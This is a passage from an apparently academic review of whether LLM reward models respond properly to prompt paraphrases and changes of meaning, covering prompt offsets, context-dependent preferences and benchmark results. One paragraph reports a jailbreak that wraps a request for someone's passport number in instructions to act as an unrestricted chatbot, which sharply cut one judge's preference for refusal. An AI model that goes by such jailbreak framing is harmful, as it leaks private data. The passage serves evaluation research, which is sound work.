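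Recent judges also react to how a response is presented. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 travel plans written for groups and made 55 versions of each. Here too the user's prompt never changed, and the versions kept the itinerary but varied features such as the order of topics or the placement of evidence. Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the versions. For medium- or high-quality plans for eight travellers, the variance of the scores was 1.10 across rewrites and 0.42 across exact repeats.

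### Four kinds of edit to a prompt

Both standards of consistency refer to meaning, but a reward model is meant to rank responses, and a change in a prompt's meaning may not change which response is best. It helps to separate the ranking of two responses from the margin, the difference between their scores under the same prompt.

| Edit to the prompt | Example | Ranking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
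| Same meaning | "What are the three primary colours…" becomes "What're the three primary colours…" | Should stay | Should stay |
| Different meaning, same best response | "Name a prime number between 8 and 12" becomes "Name a prime number between 10 and 12" | Should stay | May move |
| Different meaning, different best response | "subtractive" becomes "additive" | Should reverse | Should change sign |
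| Vague prompt made specific | "Write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza" gains a stated purpose | Should follow the purpose | Should usually grow |

When the meaning of a prompt stays the same, neither the ranking nor the margin should change. It is hard to decide what counts as the same meaning, because the wording can be part of the request. A chatty question may call for a chatty reply, as with the two tweets about the quarterback in Contrast Instructions. An edit counts as a paraphrase here only if a careful reader would want the same thing from a response to either version of the prompt.

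The prime number example shows that a change of meaning doesn't always require a new ranking. The best response is 11 under either prompt. Suppose the other candidate is 9, which isn't prime. It is in the right range under the first prompt but outside the range under the second. Because 9 is a worse answer to the second prompt, a reward model may reasonably widen the margin between the two responses, but it would be wrong to change their order. So the full form of the view, that a score should change whenever the meaning does, is too strong. The weaker claim that a score should change only when the meaning does still holds.

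The jailbreaks in reWordBench change what a prompt asks for, but Wu and colleagues still count a refusal as the better response. This is why they describe their edits as preserving either the meaning or the ranking. One jailbreak surrounds the question "What is my roofer's passport number?" with instructions to act as a chatbot without restrictions. The effect on reward models varied widely. Self-taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter generative judge, preferred the refusal 91% of the time without a jailbreak and 8% with one of the four jailbreaks. Another judge of the same size, from the Skywork series, went from 92% to 89%.

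The ranking of the two responses should reverse between the colour prompts. In the invented table of scores, the reward model's margin moves in the right direction, but response b stays ahead under both prompts. A test that records only whether scores respond to a change of meaning would pass this reward model, even though the model would still select the wrong answer to the subtractive prompt.

The number of words or letters that change is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed. One of reWordBench's typing-error edits replaces a random letter in 30% of the words, on the assumption that a reader can still recover the meaning, but it could turn "RAM" into "ROM". Deleting one word is usually harmless too, but without "subtractive", prompt A no longer has a single right answer. Someone can also rewrite an entire prompt and still ask for the same thing.

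Automatic similarity scores have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues accepted a back-translation as equivalent if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.7, whereas Shen and colleagues chose prompts with similarities between 0.75 and 0.9 because they wanted them to differ in meaning. They computed similarity with different networks, so their scales don't match exactly, but neither cut-off marks the point where meaning changes.

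*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that building a distance measure that always puts inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one could classify any new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. By the same reasoning, a similarity score that always showed when the best response changes would have to contain most of what a good reward model has learned.

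### Prompts too vague to settle the preference

Many prompts leave out information that determines which response is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that people comparing two responses agree only about 65% of the time, and attribute part of the disagreement to missing context. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most preferences between responses are not basic, because another fact about the user could reverse them.

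Their example is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response opens with vitamin C and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other with sales and supply chains. The first is better if the user is a student finishing a project for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the user is preparing for a business competition. Without knowing the user's purpose, nobody can say which response the user would prefer.

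Pitis and colleagues give a formula for what the margin should be in such a case. Write Δ for the margin between two responses, *x* for the vague prompt and *z* for a context that would complete it. Then

$$\Delta(x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\Delta(x,z),$$

so the margin for the vague prompt is the average of the margins in each context, weighted by how likely each context is given the prompt. If the nutrition class and the business competition are equally likely and the preferences equally strong, the margin is zero. Stating the purpose should then move it well away from zero, in a direction that depends on the purpose. Rewording the vague prompt should leave it near zero, where even slight noise can flip the ranking. A flipped ranking is therefore weaker evidence of a defect when the prompt is vague than when it is precise.

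Ordinary training doesn't produce this average, as Pitis and colleagues note from earlier work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the people who send the prompt want the nutrition essay and prefer the first response by a margin of 1, while 30% want the business essay and prefer the second by a margin of 4. The weighted average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, which puts the second response ahead. But if each annotator imagines one of these users and votes as that user would, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first response about 52% of the votes, and a reward model that fits the votes will put it slightly ahead. The right ranking for a vague prompt therefore depends partly on whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones, which can't be settled by reading the prompt more closely.

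To test whether reward models use stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The examples in each pair share a prompt and two responses but have opposite contexts and opposite preferences, so a model that ignores the context can only get half of them right. The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario about the user. The figures are percentages correct.

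| | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B, scalar) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral RM (7B, scalar) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| Mistral RM after training on such examples | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97.0 | 95.0 |

These models reversed their rankings most of the time when the context called for it, but the task is easier than the colour prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote responses that obviously fit their contexts, and Pitis and colleagues say they accepted easy examples to avoid ambiguous ones. A criterion that mentions nutritional facts shares vocabulary with a response about nutrition, so a model may be able to rank the responses correctly just by matching words. Scenarios state the need less directly, and every untrained model in the table did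 worse on them than on criteria.

The same models did much worse when the context contradicted what usually makes a response good. Pitis and colleagues added a statement that the user wanted low-quality responses as examples of what an assistant should not write. A model that took this into account should agree with people's ordinary preferences less than half the time. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, UltraRM agreed with those preferences 77.1% of the time without the statement and 71.9% with it. GPT-4 Turbo went from 72.0% to 39.3%. The request is odd, and UltraRM had probably seen few like it in training, but the result fits the pattern of a large response-only part, because the response's general quality outweighed a plain statement that the user didn't want it.

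When nobody states the context, a model has to infer it. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in a margin is at most the error in judging preferences within each context plus the error in judging which contexts are likely. When GPT-4 guessed a context for the Chatbot Arena prompts, UltraRM's accuracy rose only from 77.1% to 78.7%. It rose to 85.8% when GPT-4 was shown which response the person preferred, although contexts written that way partly reveal the answer. A model can also use context inferred from a person's past choices. For five invented users, the context-trained model's accuracy averaged 52.8% with no information about the user, 76.2% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from 32 earlier preferences, and 80.3% with the true profile.

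### How the two demands check each other

A reward model that ignores the prompt passes every test that paraphrases only the prompt, because its scores can't change. The problem shows up in tests of response consistency, where such a model gets about 50%.

Response consistency can't distinguish a reward model that ignores the prompt from one whose ranking rule changes at random whenever any character of the prompt changes. Both would score about 50% on Contrast Instructions. The paraphrase test can distinguish them, because when someone rewords the prompt, the first model would keep all its rankings and the second would keep about half.

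It would be better to test on the same item whether a reward model keeps its ranking when only the wording changes and reverses it when the meaning changes. The model should rank response a above response b for "What are the three primary colours in subtractive colour models?", keep that order when "What are" becomes "What're", and reverse it when "subtractive" becomes "additive". A model that ignores the prompt never meets all three conditions, and one that ranks at random under each wording meets them one time in eight. Building such items takes two edits to each prompt, and someone has to check that the first keeps the best response the same and the second changes it. RMGAP also tests reward models on paraphrased prompts.

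Some researchers treat the two demands as one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability as a reversed ranking after an edit that doesn't change people's ranking, and equates this with the inconsistency that Shen and colleagues described. Its paraphrase test keeps the prompt fixed, finds the words in each response that most affect the score, and has GPT-4o repeatedly replace them with equivalent wording until the ranking flips. A reward model could resist every such attack and still score 50% on Contrast Instructions, because it could score each response consistently while ignoring the prompt. Resistance to rewording therefore doesn't show that a reward model notices changes of meaning.

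### Whether training for stability makes reward models miss real changes

Research on image classifiers suggests that the two demands can also conflict during training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that researchers had mostly studied one of two ways in which an edited image can fool a network. It was well known that networks change their answer after small edits that make no difference to a person. They showed that networks also keep their answer after edits, including very large ones, that turn the image into something else. They call an edit semantic if it changes the label that a person would give and a nuisance if it doesn't, so their definition doesn't depend on the edit's size. (By this definition the edit to the prime-number prompt would be a nuisance, because the right answer is 11 either way.)

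In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It is perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no edit can change its answer, but it misses every real change of class. They conclude that a test of robustness has to measure accuracy, excess sensitivity and excess invariance together. A reward model that ignores the prompt likewise misses every change in the prompt's meaning, but unlike the classifier, it can still be fairly accurate by judging responses on their general quality.

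Tramèr and colleagues found the conflict in trained networks. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and altered images just enough for people to see a different digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. When images altered this way did change which digit people saw, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time. Five networks trained or designed to withstand small edits agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. In a separate series, the larger the edits a network was trained to withstand, the worse it did.

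For one of the networks, there was a mathematical proof that its answer on 87% of the test images would stay the same if the brightness of each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof was correct, but for those images it also guaranteed a wrong answer if a change within that limit turned the image into a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 edits within the limit. The network gave the original label for 96% of the edited images, but people now saw a different digit in many of them, and the network agreed with people on 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

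Networks that are too stable can still do well on ordinary tests, for reasons that apply to reward models. Such a network can fit its training data only if the data has no close neighbours with different labels and has features that predict the label without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 but does not define one. Preference data can meet both conditions, since it may contain few look-alike prompts, and traits such as length may predict the label. If a developer adds a penalty for reacting to reworded prompts, a network can reduce the penalty by relying more on such traits and less on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss will counteract this only where the training pairs require a close reading of the prompt.

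The conflict is avoidable, however. It arises because a limit on pixel changes is a poor stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Tramèr and colleagues note that the two kinds of failure are separate when every edit within the limit preserves the label. By that reasoning, a penalty on score differences between paraphrases trains a reward model to overlook changes of meaning only when the paraphrases are careless. If a paraphrasing model drops the word "subtractive", for example, the penalty trains the reward model to treat the two versions alike. In the digit experiments, training on safe edits, such as slight rotations and shifts, made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

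The strength of this effect in reward models is unknown. The digit results come from edits chosen to be as damaging as possible, in a setting where a few pixels can change the class, and users rarely phrase their prompts to defeat a reward model. The closest evidence is that the penalised model of Wu and colleagues lost 4.2 points on the original Chat Hard items. It may have become less able to detect subtle differences, or the penalty may have made it fit the training ratings less well. The penalty also involved paraphrased responses, so any insensitivity it caused would more probably be to details of the response than to details of the prompt. A fair test would train one reward model with paraphrased prompts and one without, and compare their response consistency on pairs as close as the colour prompts.

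## The view that only comparisons within one prompt count

An edit to a prompt can change which of two responses scores higher, and it can also raise or lower both scores together. On the third view of consistency, only the ranking matters, because ordinary training gives no meaning to a shift shared by all responses to a prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

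### What training leaves free

As the colour example showed, adding an arbitrary number *c*(*x*), which may vary from prompt to prompt, to every score under prompt *x* does not change the difference between the scores of two responses to that prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss, every ranking within a prompt and every best-of-*n* choice therefore stay the same.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also leads to the same policy, because the objective becomes

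$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big].$$

The developer chooses the prompts, so nothing the policy does can affect the last term, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

More preference pairs of the usual kind would not help determine *c*(*x*). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained with this loss recovers the true scores up to an additive constant as comparisons accumulate. If every comparison stays within one prompt, each prompt has its own constant. Any trained network has some offset for each prompt, but people's preferences didn't determine it.

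### Instruction consistency on the colour table

Instruction consistency measures whether a response scores higher under its own prompt than under a similar one, so it compares two scores with different offsets. To see how much this matters, suppose someone adds 2 to both of the invented colour scores under prompt B.

| | Response a (cyan, magenta, yellow) | Response b (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
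| Prompt A (subtractive) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Prompt B (additive), before | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt B (additive), after | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Response consistency has not changed, because the reward model still scores b above a under both prompts, which is wrong for prompt A and right for prompt B. But response a, which belongs to prompt A, still scores 2.0 there, while its score under prompt B has risen from 1.0 to 3.0. One judgement of instruction consistency has therefore gone from right to wrong, although the reward model would select the same responses and train the same policy as before.

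The published measure of instruction consistency can take any value if there is enough freedom in the offsets. Suppose that no prompt appears in more than one item of the test. Raising every score under each item's prompt A by a large enough amount then brings the measure to 100%, and lowering those scores enough brings it to 0%, even for a reward model that otherwise ignores the prompt. If the offsets are large and unrelated to which prompt the testers call A, the measure comes out near 50%, even for a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly.

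### A sum that the offset can't change

The four scores for an item still contain information about whether the reward model uses the prompt. Each of the four margins below is the score of a right pairing minus the score of a wrong one, so a positive margin is correct.

| Margin | Before | After adding 2 under B |
|---|---|---|
| Under prompt A, response a minus response b | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Under prompt B, response b minus response a | 2.0 | 2.0 |
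| **Sum of the response margins** | **1.5** | **1.5** |
| For response a, prompt A minus prompt B | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| For response b, prompt B minus prompt A | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Sum of the instruction margins** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The two sums are equal because they contain the same four scores with the same signs:

$$S = r(A,a)+r(B,b)-r(A,b)-r(B,a).$$

Each prompt appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the prompt offsets cancel. The response-only parts cancel for the same reason. Only the matching part remains, and it was 0.375 in size for each of the four pairings, for a total of 1.5.

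If a reward model ignores the prompt, the sum is zero on every item, whatever offsets anyone adds. Preference pairs can also determine the sum, because it consists of two margins, each within a single prompt. The sum is therefore a fairer measure than instruction consistency of whether a pair-trained reward model uses the prompt.

Each pair of margins averages 0.75, which is half the sum. The response margins lie 1.25 above and below that average because of the response-only gap between a and b. The instruction margins lay 0.25 above and below it before the shift and 1.75 after, because of the gap between the prompts' offsets. A reward model fails on response consistency when the response-only gap is larger than half the sum, and on instruction consistency when the offset gap is. Of the two gaps, only the response-only gap affects what a policy learns from comparisons within a prompt.

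A positive sum doesn't guarantee correct rankings. In the colour table the sum is 1.5, yet the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher on the subtractive question. Doubling all the scores also doubles the sum, so comparing two reward models requires dividing each model's sum by a typical spread of its scores, such as the standard deviation within a prompt. Shen and colleagues' two published measures use three of the four scores, so a rerun of their test would need only one more, the score of response b under prompt B.

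### Uses that compare scores across prompts

However, developers also compare scores across prompts, and a free offset is a defect for those uses. They may keep the top scorers from a pool or accept every response above a fixed threshold. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of human-rated responses. For five of the models, the same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other half but 46% to 60% of the responses in a successor dataset, HelpSteer2. Some of that difference may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two datasets drew their responses from different sources.

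Routing, which means deciding which language model should answer a prompt, mostly depends on comparisons within one prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models and trained a linear predictor of each model's average score from the prompt alone. Their router sends a prompt to the model with the highest predicted score after subtracting a charge for the model's cost. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so an offset raises all of their true averages equally. The offset also cancels when the router compares predictions, because the five predictors share the same training prompts, inputs and penalty, and a linear fit of this kind turns equal changes in the targets into equal changes in the predictions. An offset would matter to a router that used an expensive model only when a cheaper one's predicted score fell below a fixed level.

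Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. Training often subtracts the average score of a batch of responses to many prompts from each score, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains only response a to prompt A, with a score of 2.0, and response b to prompt B, with a score of 3.0. Both responses are right, but subtracting the batch average of 2.5 leaves the first with −0.5, so the update makes it less probable.

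Such errors roughly average out over many batches. In the basic form of the method, the update for a response is its score multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The offset's expected contribution is

$$c(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=c(x)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The offset therefore adds noise without changing the average direction. Large differences in offset also inflate the batch's standard deviation, so dividing by it weakens the signal from differences between responses to the same prompt. A developer can avoid both problems by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting that prompt's own average.

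### Whether the offsets carry information

If the offsets of pair-trained models were only noise, removing them should improve the selection of responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a version of this on 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 responses with six reward models of seven to eight billion parameters and kept each model's top 30%. Responses selected by raw score had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection.

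They then had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, and subtracted the references' average score from the scores of the four rated responses. This doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the worst-affected model, half the selected responses were replaced, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Two Claude models that rated responses directly also selected worse sets after the subtraction.

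Three of the six reward models had learned from preference pairs and three from ratings. The pair-trained models lost more on average, 0.25 points against 0.11, so their scores contained useful information about prompts that their training loss did not require them to learn. Hasanaliyev and colleagues were surprised that they could predict average scores from prompts at all. For one pair-trained reward model, their linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variance, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a network towards scoring all prompts on a single scale, or that some responses, such as refusals, may score low under any prompt.

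The subtraction experiment does not isolate the offset, though, because the average score of the reference responses also reflects how good those responses are. If a prompt is easy, the references and the rated responses may all be good, and the subtraction then removes a sound reason for keeping the rated ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that no set of references identifies a pure prompt component. Their result shows that the prompt-level part of the raw scores is useful on balance for this task, but the offset within it could still be partly arbitrary.

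The benefit also depends on the data. In the HelpSteer ratings, 26% of the variance lies between prompts, so some prompts have better responses than others. In HelpSteer2, that share is about zero in people's ratings but between 34% and 64% in the six reward models' scores, so much of the models' variation between prompts has no counterpart in the ratings. Subtracting the reference average worsened results on two other tasks. For all six models, a smaller share of responses complied with checkable instructions, and for five, the selected news summaries contained less of the required content.

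### Training scores to be comparable

Developers can make scores comparable by training on a target that has a fixed scale. If *r<sub>j</sub>* is the score and *h<sub>j</sub>* the human rating of the *j*th of *n* responses to a prompt, and *e<sub>j</sub>* = *r<sub>j</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>* is the error, the average squared error splits into two terms:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

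The first term depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second penalises any gap between a prompt's average score and its average rating, which fixes the offset.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same network on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used both terms, one used both but with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and one left out the second term. They repeated each version with five random seeds and tested on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping the top 30% of responses. These are the results for networks with 1.7 billion parameters:

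| Training target | Average rating of selected responses | Pairs ranked correctly within a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt averages | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled prompt averages | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| No prompt averages | 3.226 | 76.1% |

Training on correct averages improved the selection by 0.118 points over training without them, with a 95% interval of 0.072 to 0.160. It helped with every seed and also at the smaller size, 0.6 billion parameters. At both sizes, the network trained without averages was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy on preference pairs would therefore have picked the worse one for filtering.

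The trade-off between the two abilities did not appear in a second set of runs, in which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on HelpSteer2 preference pairs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the network with correct averages ranked 68.1% of pairs correctly within prompts, against 65.0% without averages and 66.8% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. It beat the Bradley–Terry network by 0.180 points when selecting across prompts, but by only 0.016 when picking the best of four responses to one prompt, and the smaller gap could easily be chance. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from comparisons across prompts, which is expected if the second term of the loss fixes the offset.

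A better-rated selection did not lead to a measurably better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one pool of training data with raw scores and again with centred scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Less than a third of the responses found in either selection appeared in both. The trained models won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the untrained starting model, and two judges showed no preference between them. The test was weak, because one judge gave the same verdict on at most 27% of prompts when the responses swapped places, and the other on at most 12%. It can't establish that the choice of filter makes no difference, but the practical value of scores that are comparable across prompts remains unproven.

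Users' reactions can also supply a fixed scale. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify how satisfied people seemed in the messages they sent after receiving a response. They trained on 186,000 responses with one of four labels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their network estimates the probability that the label *ℓ* exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is the expected label:

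$$r(x,y)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(\ell>k\mid x,y).$$

Adding a constant to these scores for one prompt would worsen the fit to the labels, so the offset is no longer free.

Peng and colleagues tested the model on 948 responses, measuring how often it scored a response that users received well above one that they received badly, usually to a different prompt. It did much better than the pair-trained models they compared it with. However, the test favours their model, because the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and almost the same procedure as the training labels. The model could also have learned which requests tend to leave people dissatisfied whatever the response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select HelpSteer responses, the average rating was 3.24, within the range of their six other models.

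Peng and colleagues say that scores comparable across prompts are essential for stable reinforcement learning, but they trained their policy with DPO instead. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt wouldn't change which responses were picked, so the gain is no evidence that comparability helped.

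Sun and colleagues propose that people also compare responses to different prompts. They point out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. If these comparisons linked all the prompts, the scores would be fixed except for a single constant. They also prove that, under fairly general assumptions, annotators would make fewer mistakes, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In one of their examples, annotators order 67.5% of pairs from the same prompt correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, and both follow a normal distribution, annotators order about 72.5% of pairs from different prompts correctly.

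The proof assumes that responses to all prompts can be placed on a single scale of quality. That is plausible when one response solves its user's problem and the other fails, but it is much less clear what it would mean to call a good poem better than a good explanation of ink colours. Some of the extra accuracy would also come from recognising which prompts usually get good responses, and that doesn't help a reward model choose between two responses to the same prompt.

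### When an offset becomes a preference for a format

So far, *c*(*x*) has depended only on the prompt, but a real network's errors may depend on the prompt and response together. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model tends to learn an offset for the combination of a request and the usual format of its responses, because it reads the prompt and response as one text. They call this prompt-template bias. For example, if every response to a request for a technical article is a technical article, the reward model can't learn from those pairs whether a high average score is due to the request or the format.

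The ambiguity causes harm only when the policy uses that format to answer a different request. Suppose someone asks for an advertisement and the policy writes a technical article on the right theme. If the extra score comes from the format, the article gets it and a proper advertisement doesn't, which can reverse their ranking. In terms of the colour table, what looked like a prompt offset is then a response-only part. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asked for an advertising phrase, but an ordinary reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. They show a few such cases but don't report how often these reversals happen.

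Their remedy adds a second output, *C*(*x*), which reads the network's state at the end of the prompt and learns to predict the average score of the responses. The extra loss for each preference pair is

$$\big(r(x,y_w)-C(x)\big)^2+\big(r(x,y_l)-C(x)\big)^2,$$

and the developer subtracts *C*(*x*) from the scores before reinforcement learning. With this method, the advertisement in the example came first, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article.

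The subtraction can't have caused that reversal, because *C*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. Subtracting it shifts both responses' scores equally and leaves the best policy unchanged, so the new ranking must come from the altered training. If *C*(*x*) settles at the average of the two scores, the extra loss reduces to half the squared margin between them, which discourages large margins. The loss doesn't tie the offset to any outside standard, since *C*(*x*) can rise and fall with the scores. At most it favours offsets that the second output can easily predict.

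Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they trained Llama-2-7B with their corrected reward model and with an ordinary one. The corrected version raised the policy's score on the reading benchmark DROP from 29.5 to 31.6 and on TruthfulQA from 36.6 to 38.5. It made almost no difference on the knowledge test MMLU and slightly lowered the scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MT-Bench. The correction also lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrected for response length did better, keeping chat accuracy at 88.2% and raising MT-Bench from 3.09 to 3.67, but its gains can't be credited to the prompt correction alone.

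### What remains of the two measures

The offset argument rules out instruction consistency as a test of reward models trained only on preference pairs within prompts. The 49.4% average that Shen and colleagues report could come from reward models that neglect the prompt, or from models that use it but have large, unrelated offsets. The argument also applies to Wu and colleagues' requirement that a score stay the same when someone rewords the prompt, but not to their main test, which checks the ranking of two responses after an edit.

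Instruction consistency is still a reasonable test for a reward model trained on ratings with a fixed scale, and for any model used to filter responses across prompts. In a mixed pool, the right answer to the subtractive question may be ranked against the same words given as a wrong answer to the additive one. An offset that puts the wrong answer ahead can then make the filter keep it over the right one, whether or not training could have prevented the offset.

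The argument doesn't affect response consistency, because both of the scores it compares come from the same prompt. No choice of offset can change the reward models' average of 53.6% or correct the ranking of the colour answers under prompt A. Anyone who wants to discount that result has to question the test pairs or the training data instead. Wang and colleagues' examples also give a reason to test responses in formats the prompt didn't ask for, since a bias that doesn't show up in ordinary preference pairs can change the ranking of those responses.

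## Whether current reward models use the prompt

The reward models that scored near 50% on Contrast Instructions in 2023 were small and narrowly trained. Researchers have since tested newer models by deleting the prompt, swapping it for another, and keeping the responses fixed while varying the prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the same responses in the same order whatever the prompt. If the order changes, the model has used the prompt, though perhaps not correctly.

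### Deleting the question from a mathematics problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models that judge solutions to mathematics problems. These models learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and their scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The objection about free prompt offsets doesn't apply, because this gives the scores a fixed scale. Two models came from the Skywork series and two started from Llama 3.1. One of the Llama models is an outcome reward model, which scores a solution as a whole. The other three models are process reward models, which score each step, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step.

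They first measured how much altering the input changed the scores, using 32 solutions to each question and the smaller Skywork model. Deleting the question changed scores least, attaching the solution to a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of word problems. They then had each reward model pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics benchmarks.

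| Reward model | Samples per question | No selection | Question intact | Question deleted | Wrong question attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is internally consistent, and that understanding the problem plays a smaller part than people assume. The 0.4-point loss in the first row is small, but it is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had gained. Deletion removed about 7% of the gain for the larger Skywork model, 23% for the Llama process model and 29% for the Llama outcome model.

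Another explanation for the small losses is that a solution usually restates its question. Suppose the question is what 12 notebooks cost at 3 dollars each, and the solution begins "Twelve notebooks at 3 dollars each cost 12 × 3 = 36 dollars." Someone who sees only the solution can work out the question and check the arithmetic. Changing the question to 17 notebooks makes the solution wrong, so a good reward model should lower its score. This would explain why deleting the question had little effect in the results, while changing a number had a large one.

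The last column of the table favours this explanation. A reward model that ignored the question would pick the same solutions with any question attached, so a wrong question would not reduce its benefit. But the larger Skywork model lost nearly all its benefit, and both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. Every candidate was a solution to some other problem, so there was no correct one to pick, and the poor choices aren't surprising.

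A narrower version of the claim may still be right. A reward model could catch a changed number by comparing the numbers in the question with those in the solution, without following the reasoning. A better test would keep the numbers but ask for something else, such as the change from a 50-dollar note instead of the total cost. The solution that stops at 36 would then contain the right numbers and correct arithmetic but answer the wrong question. Xu and colleagues made no such edits. Deleting the question can also hurt results only if some candidate solutions misread it, and a strong policy seldom produces such solutions. Proportional losses are larger in the Llama rows, where the policy is much weaker, which is consistent with this, but the reward models also differ between the rows.

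### Rescoring responses under other prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a broader test on the six general-purpose reward models from 2024 and 2025 that they had used in their selection experiments. They took 1,038 responses to 519 prompts in HelpSteer2 and rescored each response under substitute prompts. Some substitutes were random prompts from the dataset, and others were the prompts closest to the original, measured by either shared words or sentence vectors that represent meaning. A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the rest, which were either related prompts that asked for something else or paraphrases of the original.

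The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the original scores. The paraphrase column instead gives the average size of the change in either direction.

| Reward model | Random prompt | Nearest by words | Nearest by meaning | Related task | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 3.09 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
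| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM | 3.25 | 3.11 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA | 3.37 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

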